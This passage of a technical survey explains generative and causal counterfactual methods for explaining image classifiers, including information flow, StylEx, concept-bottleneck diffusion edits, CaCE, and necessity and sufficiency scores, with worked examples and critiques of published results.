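C measures the influence of α on Y, D measures how closely the generated inputs match the distribution of real ones, and λ is the weight on D. A generator trained without D could produce any input that greatly changes the output of f, including the adversarial patterns that a search over pixels finds. Training on D alone would give an ordinary generator. For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, with its usual training objective as D.

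### Influence as information

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wanted C to capture every way in which α can affect Y. They rejected the average causal effect, which compares average outputs, because it misses effects that leave the average unchanged. They chose information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined in 2008. It measures how much setting α reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(α → Y) = Σ_α p(α) Σ_y p(y | do(α)) · log₂ [p(y | do(α)) / p̄(y)],

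where p̄(y) is the average of p(y | do(α)) over all settings of α. For continuous factors, an integral replaces the sum over α.

Suppose objects are red or blue and square or round, with all four combinations equally common. A classifier gives "red" a probability of 0.9 for red objects and 0.1 for blue ones, whatever their shape. With neither feature set, the two classes are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the output is 1 bit. Setting the colour reduces this uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the information flow from colour to the output is 0.53 bits. Setting the shape leaves both classes equally likely, so the flow from shape is 0.

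Mutual information, I(α; Y), has the same formula but uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventional ones. It can be positive even when there is no causal influence. If every red object were square and every blue one round, shape would predict the output as well as colour does. The mutual information between shape and output would then be 0.53 bits, even though changing the shape while keeping the colour would not affect the output.

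The two measures are equal when α and β are independent. No variable in the graph then affects both α and Y, so observing a value of α tells us no more about β than setting it would. Therefore p(y | do(α)) = p(y | α), and substituting this into the formula gives I(α → Y) = I(α; Y). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues meet the condition by drawing each factor independently from a normal distribution, although independence alone does not determine which properties the factors represent. They note that mutual information generally measures correlation, and that its causal interpretation here depends on their choice of model. This interpretation is safest for generated images, because the factors that an encoder computes for real images may still be correlated.

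Because the measure averages over β, it can also miss an influence that depends on context. Suppose a classifier accepts only red squares and blue circles. Recolouring any object reverses the decision, but half the objects of each colour are accepted, so colour alone doesn't help predict the output. With colour as α and shape as β, the information flow is 0. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a variant, I(α; Y | β), that holds β fixed and would give 1 bit here. The version they use pushes the generator towards factors whose effect doesn't depend on the rest of the input. This probably makes the factors easier to understand, but the explanation could show how this classifier works only if α included both colour and shape.

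### Two classifiers with known answers

To find out what the objective rewards, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. The data follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, and the generator is linear:

G(α, β) = W_α α + W_β β + ε.

The columns of W_α and W_β are the directions in which the factors move the input, and ε is noise with variance γ. The classifier is also linear, with P(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(aᵀx). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a is the classifier's normal vector, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary. With a single factor in α, moving the input along w_α,

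P(Y = 1 | α) = Φ( α · aᵀw_α / √(1 + ‖W_βᵀa‖² + γ‖a‖²) ).

The numerator is largest when w_α points along a, and the denominator is smallest when every direction in W_β is perpendicular to a. For example, with two-dimensional data, a normal vector of length 3 and negligible noise, increasing α from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.999 if w_α points along a. If both factors are turned by 45°, the same change raises it only to 0.82, because β now also moves inputs across the boundary and weakens the effect of α.

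O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the aligned arrangement maximises the whole objective for any λ above zero. Influence and realism do not conflict here because any set of perpendicular directions reproduces such data equally well. An ordinary autoencoder could learn any of these sets, but adding the influence term selects the one that matches the classifier.

Most real data vary more in some directions than in others. In the earlier two-pixel example, both pixels are equally bright in every real picture, and the classifier is f(x) = 10x₁ − 9x₂. Its normal vector, (10, −9), is almost at right angles to the line on which the real pictures lie. A factor aligned with this vector would produce unrealistic pictures, so if λ were large enough, α would control the shared brightness instead.

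The second classifier gives class 1 a high probability only when two conditions both hold:

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a₁ᵀx) · σ(a₂ᵀx),

where σ is another S-shaped curve and a₁ and a₂ are at right angles. With two factors in α and none in β, influence and realism now conflict. When λ is small, both factors point along the diagonal between a₁ and a₂, where the class probability changes most. They are then nearly copies of each other, and the generator cannot reproduce data away from that diagonal. As λ grows, the factors spread apart on either side of the diagonal until they are close to perpendicular. Changing λ therefore changes what the factors represent as well as how realistic the pictures are.

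### Choosing K, L and λ

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues choose the three settings by treating realism as a requirement to meet before increasing influence:

1. Train with factors in β only, optimising only D. Increase L until realism stops improving.
2. Move one factor from β to α, so that K rises by one and L falls by one. Raise λ until D is close to its value from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until C stops rising, and use the settings from just before it levelled off.

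Step 1 sets the total number of factors needed to represent the data, and the later steps find how many of them the classifier's output depends on. λ has to increase with K because each extra factor in α strengthens the influence term.

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found this procedure too vague to follow without adding their own rules for when a value has levelled off or come close to another. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had arrived at K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05. Verhoeven and colleagues got K = 1, L = 9 and λ = 0.001, but the explanations did not differ significantly, so the fiftyfold difference in λ hardly mattered for that task. It may matter more in tasks with several causal factors, where λ affects the factors' directions.

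### Digits and clothes

The classifier was a small convolutional network that distinguished 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy on test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Changing the single factor in α turned a 3 into an 8 or an 8 into a 3, and the classifier's decision changed with it. Changing the seven factors in β altered the digit's thickness, slant and other aspects of style, but not the decision. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared this explanation with those from LIME and three other methods that mark important pixels. The strokes that close the loops of an 8 lie in the same pixels that show the digit's thickness and slant, so a map of important pixels cannot show which of these properties a pixel reflects.

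One experiment used a classifier of the digits 1, 4 and 9, with two factors in each group. Changing one causal factor in small steps gradually closed the left branch of a 4 into the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place.

The numerical tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a classifier that told T-shirts, dresses and coats apart with 95.2% accuracy. The procedure gave K = 2, L = 4 and λ = 0.05. The factors in α had a large information flow to the output, and those in β had a small one. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then encoded held-out pictures, replaced one factor in each code with a random value, decoded the result and measured the classifier's accuracy. Randomising a factor in α lowered accuracy substantially, while randomising one in β barely changed it. Verhoeven and colleagues got the same pattern and extended the test to both sets of digits.

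The test confirms that training separated the factors as intended and that the separation holds on new pictures, but it is weaker evidence about which properties the classifier uses. If a random value of α turns a dress into a coat, any good classifier will answer "coat", which counts as an error because the label is still "dress". Two classifiers that recognise coats by different details could therefore lose the same amount of accuracy.

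O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also use the value of C to judge whether the generator is powerful enough. With three classes, the output can carry at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Training reached an information flow of about 1.486 bits, which leaves at most 0.099 bits of uncertainty about the output once α is known. The error rate of the best guess is at most half that number, so someone who knew only α could predict the classifier's output with an error below 5%. They conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. However, the calculation uses pictures drawn from the generator, so it doesn't cover the classifier's behaviour on real photographs that the generator reproduces badly.

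C and D have to be checked together. When the generator was too small, with 8 filters per layer instead of 64, changing α still altered the decision and changing β did not, but the generated images only weakly resembled the training images.

The cost of the method limits where it can be used. For the digits 3 and 8, each estimate of C required drawing 100 values of α, pairing each with 25 values of β, and decoding and classifying all 2,500 pictures. Verhoeven and colleagues measured the training times:

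| Data | Classifier | Ordinary autoencoder | Autoencoder with the influence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1 min 11 s | 5 min 24 s | 34 min 25 s |
| Digits 1, 4 and 9 | 2 min 47 s | 5 min 17 s | 25 min 4 s |
| Clothing | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 58 s | 23 min 40 s |

Verhoeven and colleagues also tried to explain a classifier of film reviews. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the text took more than five hours, so they did that first and added the influence term afterwards, but the factors never separated. Text generators of this type are hard to train anyway, so the failure may not be due to the influence term. They still doubt that the method, as implemented, will work beyond small datasets and simple classifiers.

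### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes the generative explanations of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues as the earlier method closest in spirit to its own, but notes that they work only on small images and show only one change at a time. Its method, StylEx, makes several separate changes to realistic photographs. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network in which a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls the generator. Earlier research had found that many of these coordinates each control a single visible property, such as whether a mouth is open.

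An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns nothing about the classifier. StylEx trains it as follows:

1. Encode a photograph x as w = E(x).
2. Append the classifier's output f(x) to w, and compute the style coordinates from the combined list with a linear layer.
3. Generate a picture x′ from these coordinates.
4. Adjust the encoder and generator so that x′ looks real to the discriminator, resembles x and gets the same output from f.

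The last requirement is the classifier loss,

L_cls = Σ_y f_y(x′) · log [f_y(x′) / f_y(x)],

where f_y is the probability of class y. It is zero when f gives both pictures the same probabilities. If the generator redraws a diseased retina as a healthy one, the two outputs differ and the loss rises, even if the missing lesion covers only a few pixels.

This loss rewards the generator for preserving the classifier's output, whereas the influence term of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues rewards it for giving α control over that output. StylEx therefore does not decide during training which coordinates should matter. It looks for them afterwards with a search called AttFind:

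1. Collect photographs that f does not assign to the target class.
2. For each photograph, raise and lower every style coordinate in turn, redraw the picture and record how the score of the target class changes.
3. Average the changes over the photographs, and discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
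4. Remove the photographs whose scores this change raises by more than a set threshold.
5. Repeat until there are enough coordinates or no photographs are left.

Step 4 makes the list more varied, because each new coordinate has to account for photographs that the earlier ones left unexplained. But like covering one eye at a time, changing one coordinate at a time may miss properties that affect the classifier only when they change together. The averaging can also hide a coordinate that raises the score for half the photographs and lowers it for the rest.

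StylEx has two ways of choosing coordinates from the list to explain a classifier's decision about a single photograph. Independent selection ranks the coordinates by how much each one alone changes the classifier's output for that photograph. Subset selection repeatedly adds the coordinate with the largest further effect until the decision changes. For one leaf that a classifier labelled "sick", three changes each had a small effect but together reversed the decision.

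### What the classifier adds to the training

To test whether training the generator with the classifier helps, *Explaining in Style* compares its method with two alternatives. One applies AttFind to a generator trained without the classifier. The other is an earlier method that picks coordinates of a standard StyleGAN2 by how much their values differ between classes. The measure, taken for each of six classifiers, is how many of 1,000 random pictures change class after edits to at most ten coordinates.

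| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, generator trained without the classifier | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Age, as perceived | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Gender, as perceived | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, probably because any good generator of faces has to produce glasses, hair and beards. It made the largest difference for retinas, where the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so no edit could show disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten edits were seldom enough to reverse the classifier's decision, but StylEx reversed 94% of the decisions with 40 edits.

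*Explaining in Style* also reports a user study that tests whether people can recognise what a coordinate changes, since a high share of reversed decisions does not show this. Participants saw animations of one coordinate changing in two pictures, then chose which of two other animations showed the same coordinate, so guessing would be right half the time. With StylEx coordinates, participants were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs and 92% for leaves. With coordinates from the earlier method, the figures were 78%, 85%, 65% and 91%. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, their descriptions had a word in common, such as "glasses".

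These figures show that people can recognise most of the changes, but the study left out the most important case, retinas, which was the only one where the method depended entirely on the classifier's help. For retinas, the evidence is that the top coordinates resembled known signs of disease. The comparison also changed both the generator and the method of choosing coordinates, so it cannot show which of them made the StylEx changes easier to recognise.

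van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx in different software and loaded the only publicly available trained model, which explains the classifier of perceived age. They found the same four leading properties: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. Participants in their repeat of the user study were right 94% of the time for perceived gender and 98% for perceived age. But they could not check the classifier's contribution, because that would have required training several generators, and the original training had taken about a week on eight graphics processors. Their own training runs on small pictures of digits were unstable, and some never converged. They judged it impractical to apply StylEx to many domains, since each needs a new generator.

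### Medical images and a panel of experts

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. To tie the generator more closely to the classifier, the team required the generated picture to produce similar activity inside the network as well as a similar output. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each coordinate changed and why the classifier might respond to it.

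Cataract detection served as a check because people can do it too. StylEx identified the spoke-shaped opacities that mark one type of cataract and a dimmer red reflection from the back of the eye. For the other tasks, several of the changes matched associations in the medical literature, such as wider retinal veins in smokers and narrower retinal arteries in people with high blood pressure.

Some changes pointed to faults in the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the score of a classifier that detects low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. The exposure of chest X-rays affected the prediction of abnormality. The panel attributed this to hospitals often using portable machines, whose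 exposure varies more, for patients too sick to leave their beds.

Thickening the pale ring around the cornea also seemed to have the wrong effect. It lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, even though both the ring and poor control become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were healthier than average.

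Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to assess causality. This is right about the causes of disease, but the experiment did measure how each edited picture affected the classifier's score. It is uncertain, though, whether the eyeliner was the only thing that changed. They also warn that the method may not consistently explain why a model gave a particular output for a given patient. Sometimes the experts could see a change but not describe or interpret it, and large changes to a coordinate could make the picture unrealistic. Training also works best on images with a standard layout, such as X-rays, and can work poorly on varied ones, such as clinical photographs of skin.

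### A classifier inside the diffusion model

Later work on counterfactual images has mostly moved to diffusion models. According to *FiRe* (2026), this shift began with DiME, which guides denoising with gradients from the classifier being explained. Some later methods add text prompts or other supervision from outside the classifier.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, put a classifier inside the diffusion model instead. Their method, C-VCE, uses a concept bottleneck, a layer that estimates the probability of each item on a list of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and passes these estimates to the rest of the network. It edits a photograph in five steps:

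1. Compress the photograph with an autoencoder and add noise to the result.
2. Let the first half of the network estimate the probability of each concept from the noisy version.
3. Replace these estimates with chosen values, for example changing "smiling" from 0 to 1, and let the second half predict the noise to remove.
4. Use this prediction only in the parts of the picture that most affect the concept's probability, and pull the other parts back towards the original.
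5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then decode.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. When they added smiles, C-VCE changed pixels by 31% less on average. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's pictures and 3.8% of the other method's. A separate classifier recognised the intended change in 97.9% of C-VCE's pictures, slightly fewer than the 99.8% for the DVCE version.

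It is doubtful that these pictures explain an existing classifier, because the concept layer learns from the dataset's labels and no part of the training objective uses the output of any other classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had made it a principle to derive the explanation from the classifier's output instead of the true classes, and C-VCE does the opposite. If two companies had different smile classifiers, Latent Shift could give them different explanations from the same autoencoder, because it follows the gradient of the classifier in question. C-VCE would give both companies the same picture. One diagram in the paper attributes the gradient in step 4 to an external classifier, but that classifier would still influence only where the edit is made, not what it looks like.

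The pictures also do not fully explain the built-in classifier. Step 3 overwrites the classifier's estimates, so the pictures show what the second half of the network generates for "smiling", not which features the first half used to detect a smile.

Oueslati and colleagues tried to use both methods to add beards to women, who almost never have beards in CelebA. DVCE changed the separate classifier's decision for 75% of the pictures, though often by pasting on unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE did so for only 1.3%, because it had learned that the combination is very rare and left the faces mostly unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues count this in its favour, since it keeps the pictures plausible. But the 1.3% is uninformative about whether a beard detector also works on women, because the detector hardly ever received a picture of a woman with a beard. The 75% is at least some evidence about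 the detector, although artefacts may have caused some of the changed decisions.

C-VCE can still supply test pictures for an existing classifier f. If an analyst runs f on a photograph and on its edited version, any difference in the score is an effect of the edit. That is how Oueslati and colleagues obtained the 97.9% for smiles. An unchanged score could mean that f ignores the concept or that the edit failed. The analyst can test only the concepts on the list, so the test would reveal f's reliance on a watermark only if the watermark happened to accompany one of them in the data. Training the concept layer on f's outputs instead of the dataset's labels would tie the edits more closely to f, but Oueslati and colleagues do not try this.

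## Intervening on named attributes through a causal model

When a generator learns its latent factors without labels, someone has to work out afterwards what each factor changes. Some datasets make this unnecessary because people have already labelled the attributes. CelebA, for example, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young", "grey hair" and "smiling". An analyst can pick an attribute by name and ask how changing it would affect the classifier's output. But attributes affect one another. Hair tends to turn grey with age, so the analyst has to decide whether making a face older should also change its hair.

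Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, use a causal graph to decide this. One of their graphs has an arrow from youth to grey hair and another from grey hair to the image. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a graph of which attributes affect which. From the labels, estimate how each attribute depends on its causes, such as how often old and young people have grey hair.
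2. Encode the photograph x together with its attribute labels a, as z = E(x, a). The code z should capture everything that the labels leave out, such as the pose and the background.
3. Set the chosen attribute to a new value, and update the attributes that depend on it. This gives a new list, a′.
4. Generate two pictures from the same code: the reconstruction G(z, a) and the edited picture G(z, a′).
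5. Run the classifier f on both and compare the outputs.

Steps 2 to 4 follow Pearl's method for working out what would have happened in a particular case. The causal literature calls the result a counterfactual whether or not the classifier's decision changes.

Dash and colleagues applied the procedure to a classifier that labels CelebA faces "attractive" or "not attractive". For each edit, they subtracted the share of pictures it moved out of the "attractive" class from the share it moved in. The difference was 0.041 when the edit gave people brown hair, 0.164 when it also gave them pale skin, and −0.009 when it only flipped the picture horizontally. Retraining the classifier with a penalty for treating a picture and its edited version differently reduced the difference for brown hair and pale skin to 0.012 and hardly changed the accuracy.

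### Age and grey hair

Suppose 70% of old people and 10% of young people have grey hair, and nothing affects both age and hair colour. A classifier uses only the hair. It gives "old" a probability of 0.9 if the hair is grey and 0.2 otherwise. If we set everyone's age and let their hair follow, the average outputs are

old: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

young: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

Setting age to old instead of young therefore raises the output by 0.42. If we change age but keep each person's hair as it was, the output doesn't change.

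| Intervention | Change in output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Make people old instead of young and let their hair follow | 0.42 | How would the output change if these people were old? |
| Make people old instead of young but keep their hair | 0 | Does the classifier use any sign of age besides hair? |
| Make hair grey | 0.7 | How does the classifier respond to hair colour? |

The first number is a total effect and the second is a direct effect. Heskes and colleagues use the same distinction to split Shapley values. The total effect depends on the population as well as the classifier. If more old people dyed their hair and only 30% of them were grey, the average output for old people would be 0.41 and the effect of age would fall to 0.14, even though the classifier had not changed. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier treats older people differently needs the total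 effect, while a developer looking for the cue it uses needs the other two numbers.

The answer for one person can differ from the average. If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, the percentages imply that 10% of people would be grey whether young or old, 60% only when old, and 30% never. A young woman whose hair is not grey cannot be in the first group, so the probability that she would be grey if she were old is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Her expected output would be 0.67 instead of 0.69, because her present hair colour makes her more likely to be someone who never goes grey.

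Without the assumption, the probability that she would be grey could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.78, because up to 10% of people might be grey only when young. No survey of hair colour among old and young people could narrow this range. Dash and colleagues note more generally that two causal models can match on every observation and every intervention but differ on individual cases.

### The causal concept effect

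Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is the image. The average is usually over many images, so this is a summary of the classifier's behaviour, not a local explanation. Their causal model changes one concept and leaves all the others as they were. In the age example, it therefore gives 0 for age and 0.7 for grey hair. The same formula would give 0.42 for age under a model in which hair responds to age, so the number means little unless we know which model produced it.

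Goyal and colleagues focus mainly on concepts that occur together. If cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, a bicycle classifier will give higher scores on average to pictures with cars, even if it ignores the cars. To separate the effects of such concepts, they train a variational autoencoder whose decoder takes a concept label and a class label as well as a latent code. They can then estimate a concept's effect either by decoding random codes twice, with and without the concept, or by encoding real pictures and decoding them with the concept label reversed.

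In one test, a classifier sorted pictures of a single red or green bar into horizontal and vertical. Goyal and colleagues could recolour the bars directly, so they knew the true effect of colour. The last column of the table gives the ordinary difference between the classifier's average outputs for red and green bars.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | Estimate from random codes | Estimate from encoded pictures | Observed difference |
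|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The estimate from random codes was close to the truth in all three cases, while the observed difference was always too large. Encoding real pictures gave an effect that was much too small in two of them. This is a problem for local explanations, because only the version with an encoder can explain a particular picture. Part of the error may come from comparing the edited picture with the original photograph rather than with its reconstruction.

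Goyal and colleagues also recommend two checks on the image model. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. For a classifier of coloured digits, changing the class label had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. They point out that failing these checks suggests an estimate is badly wrong, but passing them does not prove it correct.

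### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect does not show how often a decision would change. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use two probabilities that do. For an attribute A and a decision Y, each either 0 or 1,

necessity = P(Y_{A←0} = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1),

sufficiency = P(Y_{A←1} = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0).

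Y_{A←0} is the decision the classifier would make if we set A to 0. Necessity is the probability that removing the attribute would reverse the decision, among cases that have the attribute and a positive decision. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the attribute would produce a positive decision, among cases that have neither.

To apply these to the age example, suppose the classifier returns "old" whenever the hair is grey and "young" otherwise, and again assume that nobody is grey only when young. 70% of old people are grey, and 60% are grey but would not be if they were young, so the necessity of old age is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. The sufficiency of old age is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. If we kept everyone's hair as it was, both would be 0. For grey hair itself, both are 1.

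Alipour and colleagues estimate these probabilities with StyleGAN2 and an extra network called a shift predictor, which takes a latent code and a list of desired attribute values and returns a new code. The shift predictor is trained so that an attribute classifier detects the desired values in the new picture, with a penalty for moving the code far. They used 200 generated faces to explain a classifier of attractiveness. Making a face younger or adding heavy make-up was most often sufficient to change a decision to "attractive". Faces already classified as attractive were most likely to lose the label if they became bald or gained a moustache.

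As a check, Alipour and colleagues also explained a logistic regression with known coefficients. As expected, attributes with negative coefficients, such as baldness, had high necessity scores for being left unchanged.

Alipour and colleagues assume that their six attributes are independent, but in their pictures, other attributes often change along with the requested one, so it is unclear what the intervention changes. They take this as a sign that the shift predictor produces realistic combinations. But if making a face bald also makes it look more male, the score for baldness includes some of the effect of apparent sex, and the method has no causal graph to determine how much it should include. They acknowledge that the method does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes, and propose learning a causal model to do so.

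### A classifier of young and old faces

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine sufficiency scores with an explicit graph. Their framework consists of a causal model of named attributes, a generator that turns the attributes and all other information about a picture into an image, and the classifier. They tested it on a CelebA classifier that labels people "young" or "old", using StarGAN, an existing image-editing network, as the generator.

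The graph covers youth, gender, grey hair, glasses and make-up. Youth and gender both affect grey hair, and youth also affects glasses. A program found dependences between the labels, and a language model chose the direction of each arrow. Bjøru and colleagues then selected rules for how each attribute responds to its causes. With two yes-or-no causes, there are 16 possible rules for grey hair. They excluded rules under which someone would be grey when young but not when old, and arrived at five that fit the data. Under the fitted model, 77% of people never go grey, 15% would be grey only as old men, and 7% would be grey whenever they were old. Few people in CelebA have grey hair, so these shares probably do not hold for the general population.

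The table gives the sufficiency of four changes for turning the decision "young" into "old".

| Change | Probability that the decision becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Make the person old and let hair and glasses follow | 0.972 |
| Make the hair grey | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove make-up | 0.000 |

Grey hair was sufficient for 58% of men but only 18% of women. This could reveal a bias in the classifier, but Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures with added grey hair were lower in quality, which may have contributed to the changed decisions.

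For one woman, the sufficiency of old age depended entirely on the causal graph. When StarGAN made her face older without changing her hair or adding glasses, the classifier still labelled her "young". It labelled her "old" if StarGAN also gave her grey hair, glasses or both. Under the causal model, the probability that old age would lead to at least one of these was 0.121, so the sufficiency was 0.121. Treating the attributes as independent gives 0. Bjøru and colleagues also considered every set of rules consistent with the graph and the data, and the sufficiency always lay between 0.121 and 0.138.

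On average, the graph made little difference to the effect of age (0.972 with it and 0.966 without). The age edit also adds signs that are not in the graph, such as wrinkles, and these were usually enough to change the decision. The graph mattered more for a second classifier, which judged attractiveness. Among young women without make-up whom it labelled unattractive, adding make-up was sufficient to reverse the decision with probability 0.410, compared with 0.353 if the attributes were independent. In that graph, make-up also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched.

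Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because a direct effect depends on which attributes the analyst lists. The effect of age is entirely direct if age is the only attribute listed, but its direct effect is zero if the list also includes every visible sign of age. This is a good reason not to interpret a direct effect without the list. But a total effect doesn't describe the classifier alone, because it also depends on how the attributes influence one another in the population, as the hair dye example shows.

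### Causal image models built from foundation models

Labelling attributes and drawing a graph take time and expertise. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) uses large pretrained models for both. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, lists the main concepts in a picture and proposes a graph of how they affect one another. It then selects a concept to change and predicts which others would change as a result. For example, changing the weather from rainy to dry also dries a person's hair. Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, redraws the picture. Its attention maps, which link words to parts of the image, help confine each change to the right area.

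Komanduri and Wu tested the system on 150 photographs. A vision-language model judged whether each edited picture showed the intended values. The system averaged 0.808, compared with 0.767 and 0.705 for two standard editing methods, and its pictures also stayed closer to the originals. The pictures usually match the proposed changes, but the scores do not measure whether those changes are causally correct.

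Komanduri and Wu did not use the system to explain a classifier, though an analyst could by running f on the pictures before and after an edit. One difficulty is that the language model outputs a single outcome instead of a probability for each possible outcome. In the age example, if the language model always gave old people grey hair, the classifier's output for the young woman would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, whereas the causal model gives an average of 0.67.

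### Wrong graphs and missing attributes

A mistake in the graph can change the explanation even if every picture is perfect. If the analyst reversed the arrow between age and grey hair, setting age would leave hair unchanged and the effect would be 0 instead of 0.42. The analyst cannot determine the direction from the age and hair labels alone, because either arrow could produce the same correlation.

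Some correlated attributes should not be connected by an arrow in the causal graph. In CelebA, age and gender are correlated, but Bjøru and colleagues consider this an accident of the data and leave the two unconnected. With an arrow from gender to youth, changing a person's gender could also have changed their age. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling as shorthand for the influence of social expectations, though they concede the link might instead reflect how the photographs were chosen. Dash and colleagues do not edit the "male" label, because they found it hard to draw a graph for gender that was free of social bias. They say their method relies on an accurate graph and is not suitable for deployment.

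Leaving out an attribute can hide what the classifier uses, just as leaving a concept off the list can in C-VCE. Bjøru and colleagues therefore warn against listing only the attributes that ought to matter.

A missing attribute can also change along with a listed one. Suppose older people in a dataset usually wear formal clothes, and clothing is not on the list. A generator trained on these pictures may add a suit whenever it makes someone older, and the analyst would mistake the suit's effect for an effect of age. Adding clothing to the list helps because StarGAN's training then checks the two attributes separately, but this requires clothing to be labelled in the dataset.

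### Edits that amplify other attributes

Even with a correct graph and a complete list, the image model may change attributes that should stay the same. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) identified one form of this problem in a model that edits the race, sex or disease status shown in a chest X-ray. The graph treats these three attributes as independent, but changing one made the others more pronounced, so a healthy man's X-ray could look even healthier after the model changed the sex it showed.

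The cause was a training step meant to make the edits effective. Without it, many edits failed to show the requested disease status. The step rewards the generator when separate attribute predictors recognise every label in the edited picture, including unchanged ones. Suppose a predictor gives a mild case of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) a probability of 0.65. When the generator changes the patient's race, training also pushes this probability towards 1, which makes the disease look more severe.

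Xia and colleagues measured the problem with the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For disease, the AUC was 94.2% on real X-rays and 97.8% after the model changed the patients' sex. For race, it rose from 93.8% to 97.3% after the model changed disease status. To correct this, they replaced the fixed labels of unchanged attributes with the probabilities predicted from the original X-ray, such as 0.65 for the mild case. The increase in AUC then shrank from 3.6 points to 0.3 for disease and from 3.5 points to 0.0 for race.

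Amplification could mislead someone explaining a disease classifier. A classifier that ignored sex would still change its output after an edit to sex, because the edit would also strengthen or weaken the signs of disease. Scores would tend to rise for patients with the disease and fall for healthy ones, so the average effect might be close to zero even though many local explanations were wrong.

The same research group later found another cause of amplification in diffusion models. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, examine the usual way of strengthening an edit, which combines two predictions of the noise in a picture:

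ε(∅) + ω · [ε(c) − ε(∅)].

Here ε(c) is the prediction when the model receives the list of attributes c, and ε(∅) is the prediction without it. A weight ω above 1 exaggerates the influence of the list. Because the list contains every attribute, this also exaggerates attributes that the edit should not change. In one case, adding a smile to a face also made the person look older and added glasses.

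Their solution uses the graph to split the attributes into those the intervention affects and those it does not. Each group gets its own weight, so the analyst can strengthen the edit without strengthening everything else. They compared the methods by changing the patients' sex in chest X-rays and measuring how much the AUC rose, relative to images made without extra guidance, for attributes that should have stayed the same. It rose by 10.7 points with a single weight, 5.7 with the earlier model that had predicted probabilities as labels, and 0.6 with separate weights. The new method requires no retraining if the model already encodes each attribute separately. However, users have to find suitable weights by trial and error, and the method relies on the graph to group the attributes.

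## When a latent change is evidence about the classifier

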